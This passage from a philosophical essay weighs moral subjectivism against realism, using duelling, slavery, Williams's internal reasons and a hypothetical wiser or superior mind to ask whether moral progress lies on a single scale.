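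This doesn't cover every case. An inquisitor who becomes more thorough meets his own standards better without making moral progress. And when people stopped duelling, they dropped the code of honour rather than living up to it more fully. The subjectivist can say that duellists would have rejected the code if they had reflected, which may be true of some of them. Or the subjectivist can say that giving it up was progress by later standards, which is true but less impressive.

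Kitcher's idea of solving problems works better for duelling, since a society in which men shoot each other over insults has an obvious problem. But it is hard to say whose problems count. Slavery was a terrible problem for the enslaved, but slaveholders earned income from it, so their problem was abolition. If everyone's problems count equally, the account assumes something very like utilitarian impartiality. If only the problems that a society recognises count, then slavery is not a problem in a society that ignores its slaves.

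A consistent subjectivist admits that she judges by her present values. Those values give the suffering of the enslaved far more weight than the slaveholders' income, so she counts abolition as progress. The realist also uses his present moral beliefs to identify progress, but he adds that they are true. The subjectivist gives up the idea of a single scale on which slaveholders, abolitionists and greater minds can all be ranked. Humans could keep improving by human standards forever without getting closer to what a greater mind values, and that mind could improve by its own standards without ever adopting ours. The intelligence-gap argument requires a single line of progress from crickets to humans and beyond, which does not exist on this account.

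### Cruelty, and listening to a wiser mind

Savulescu objects that on Williams's account "anything goes", so parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that this leaves out most of what Williams said. For Williams, a person has a reason to do something if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it. Those motivations include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as present desires. Deliberation includes imagination, so a neglectful father who tried to picture his son's evenings alone might discover that he had a reason to go home.

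Some people could deliberate perfectly and still not care. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has nothing in his character that would lead him to stop. He thought we can call such a man selfish and brutal and wish he were different, but that it adds nothing to insist he has a reason to be nicer. A subjectivist can still condemn him, because she objects to what cruelty does to people, whether or not the cruel person shares her objection. She can apply the same objection to herself and refuse Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill.

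The subjectivist can't say that the man has overlooked a fact that holds whatever anyone wants. Many people feel they mean exactly that when they call torture wrong, so for them subjectivism will always leave something out. The disagreement makes less practical difference than one might expect, because a cruel superior being that didn't care would ignore both the realist who told it that it was mistaken and the subjectivist who could tell it only that it was cruel.

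Subjectivists can explain humility more easily than it first appears. Williams's reasonable aliens believe that cultural independence makes societies unstable. That is a claim about causes, and humans would be foolish to dismiss it if the aliens had run peaceful societies for a million years. Whether keeping Basque or the Catholic Mass is worth some instability is a question about values, which the aliens' experience doesn't answer.

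A greater mind might also be able to predict what a committed utilitarian would think after a thousand years of reflection by methods she approves of, and tell her that she would no longer believe that only well-being matters. If she accepted idealised subjectivism and trusted the prediction, she would have good reason to doubt the utilitarian idea of good. But the prediction would be only about her. Another utilitarian, who trusts different intuitions and would reflect differently, might still accept the idea after a thousand years.
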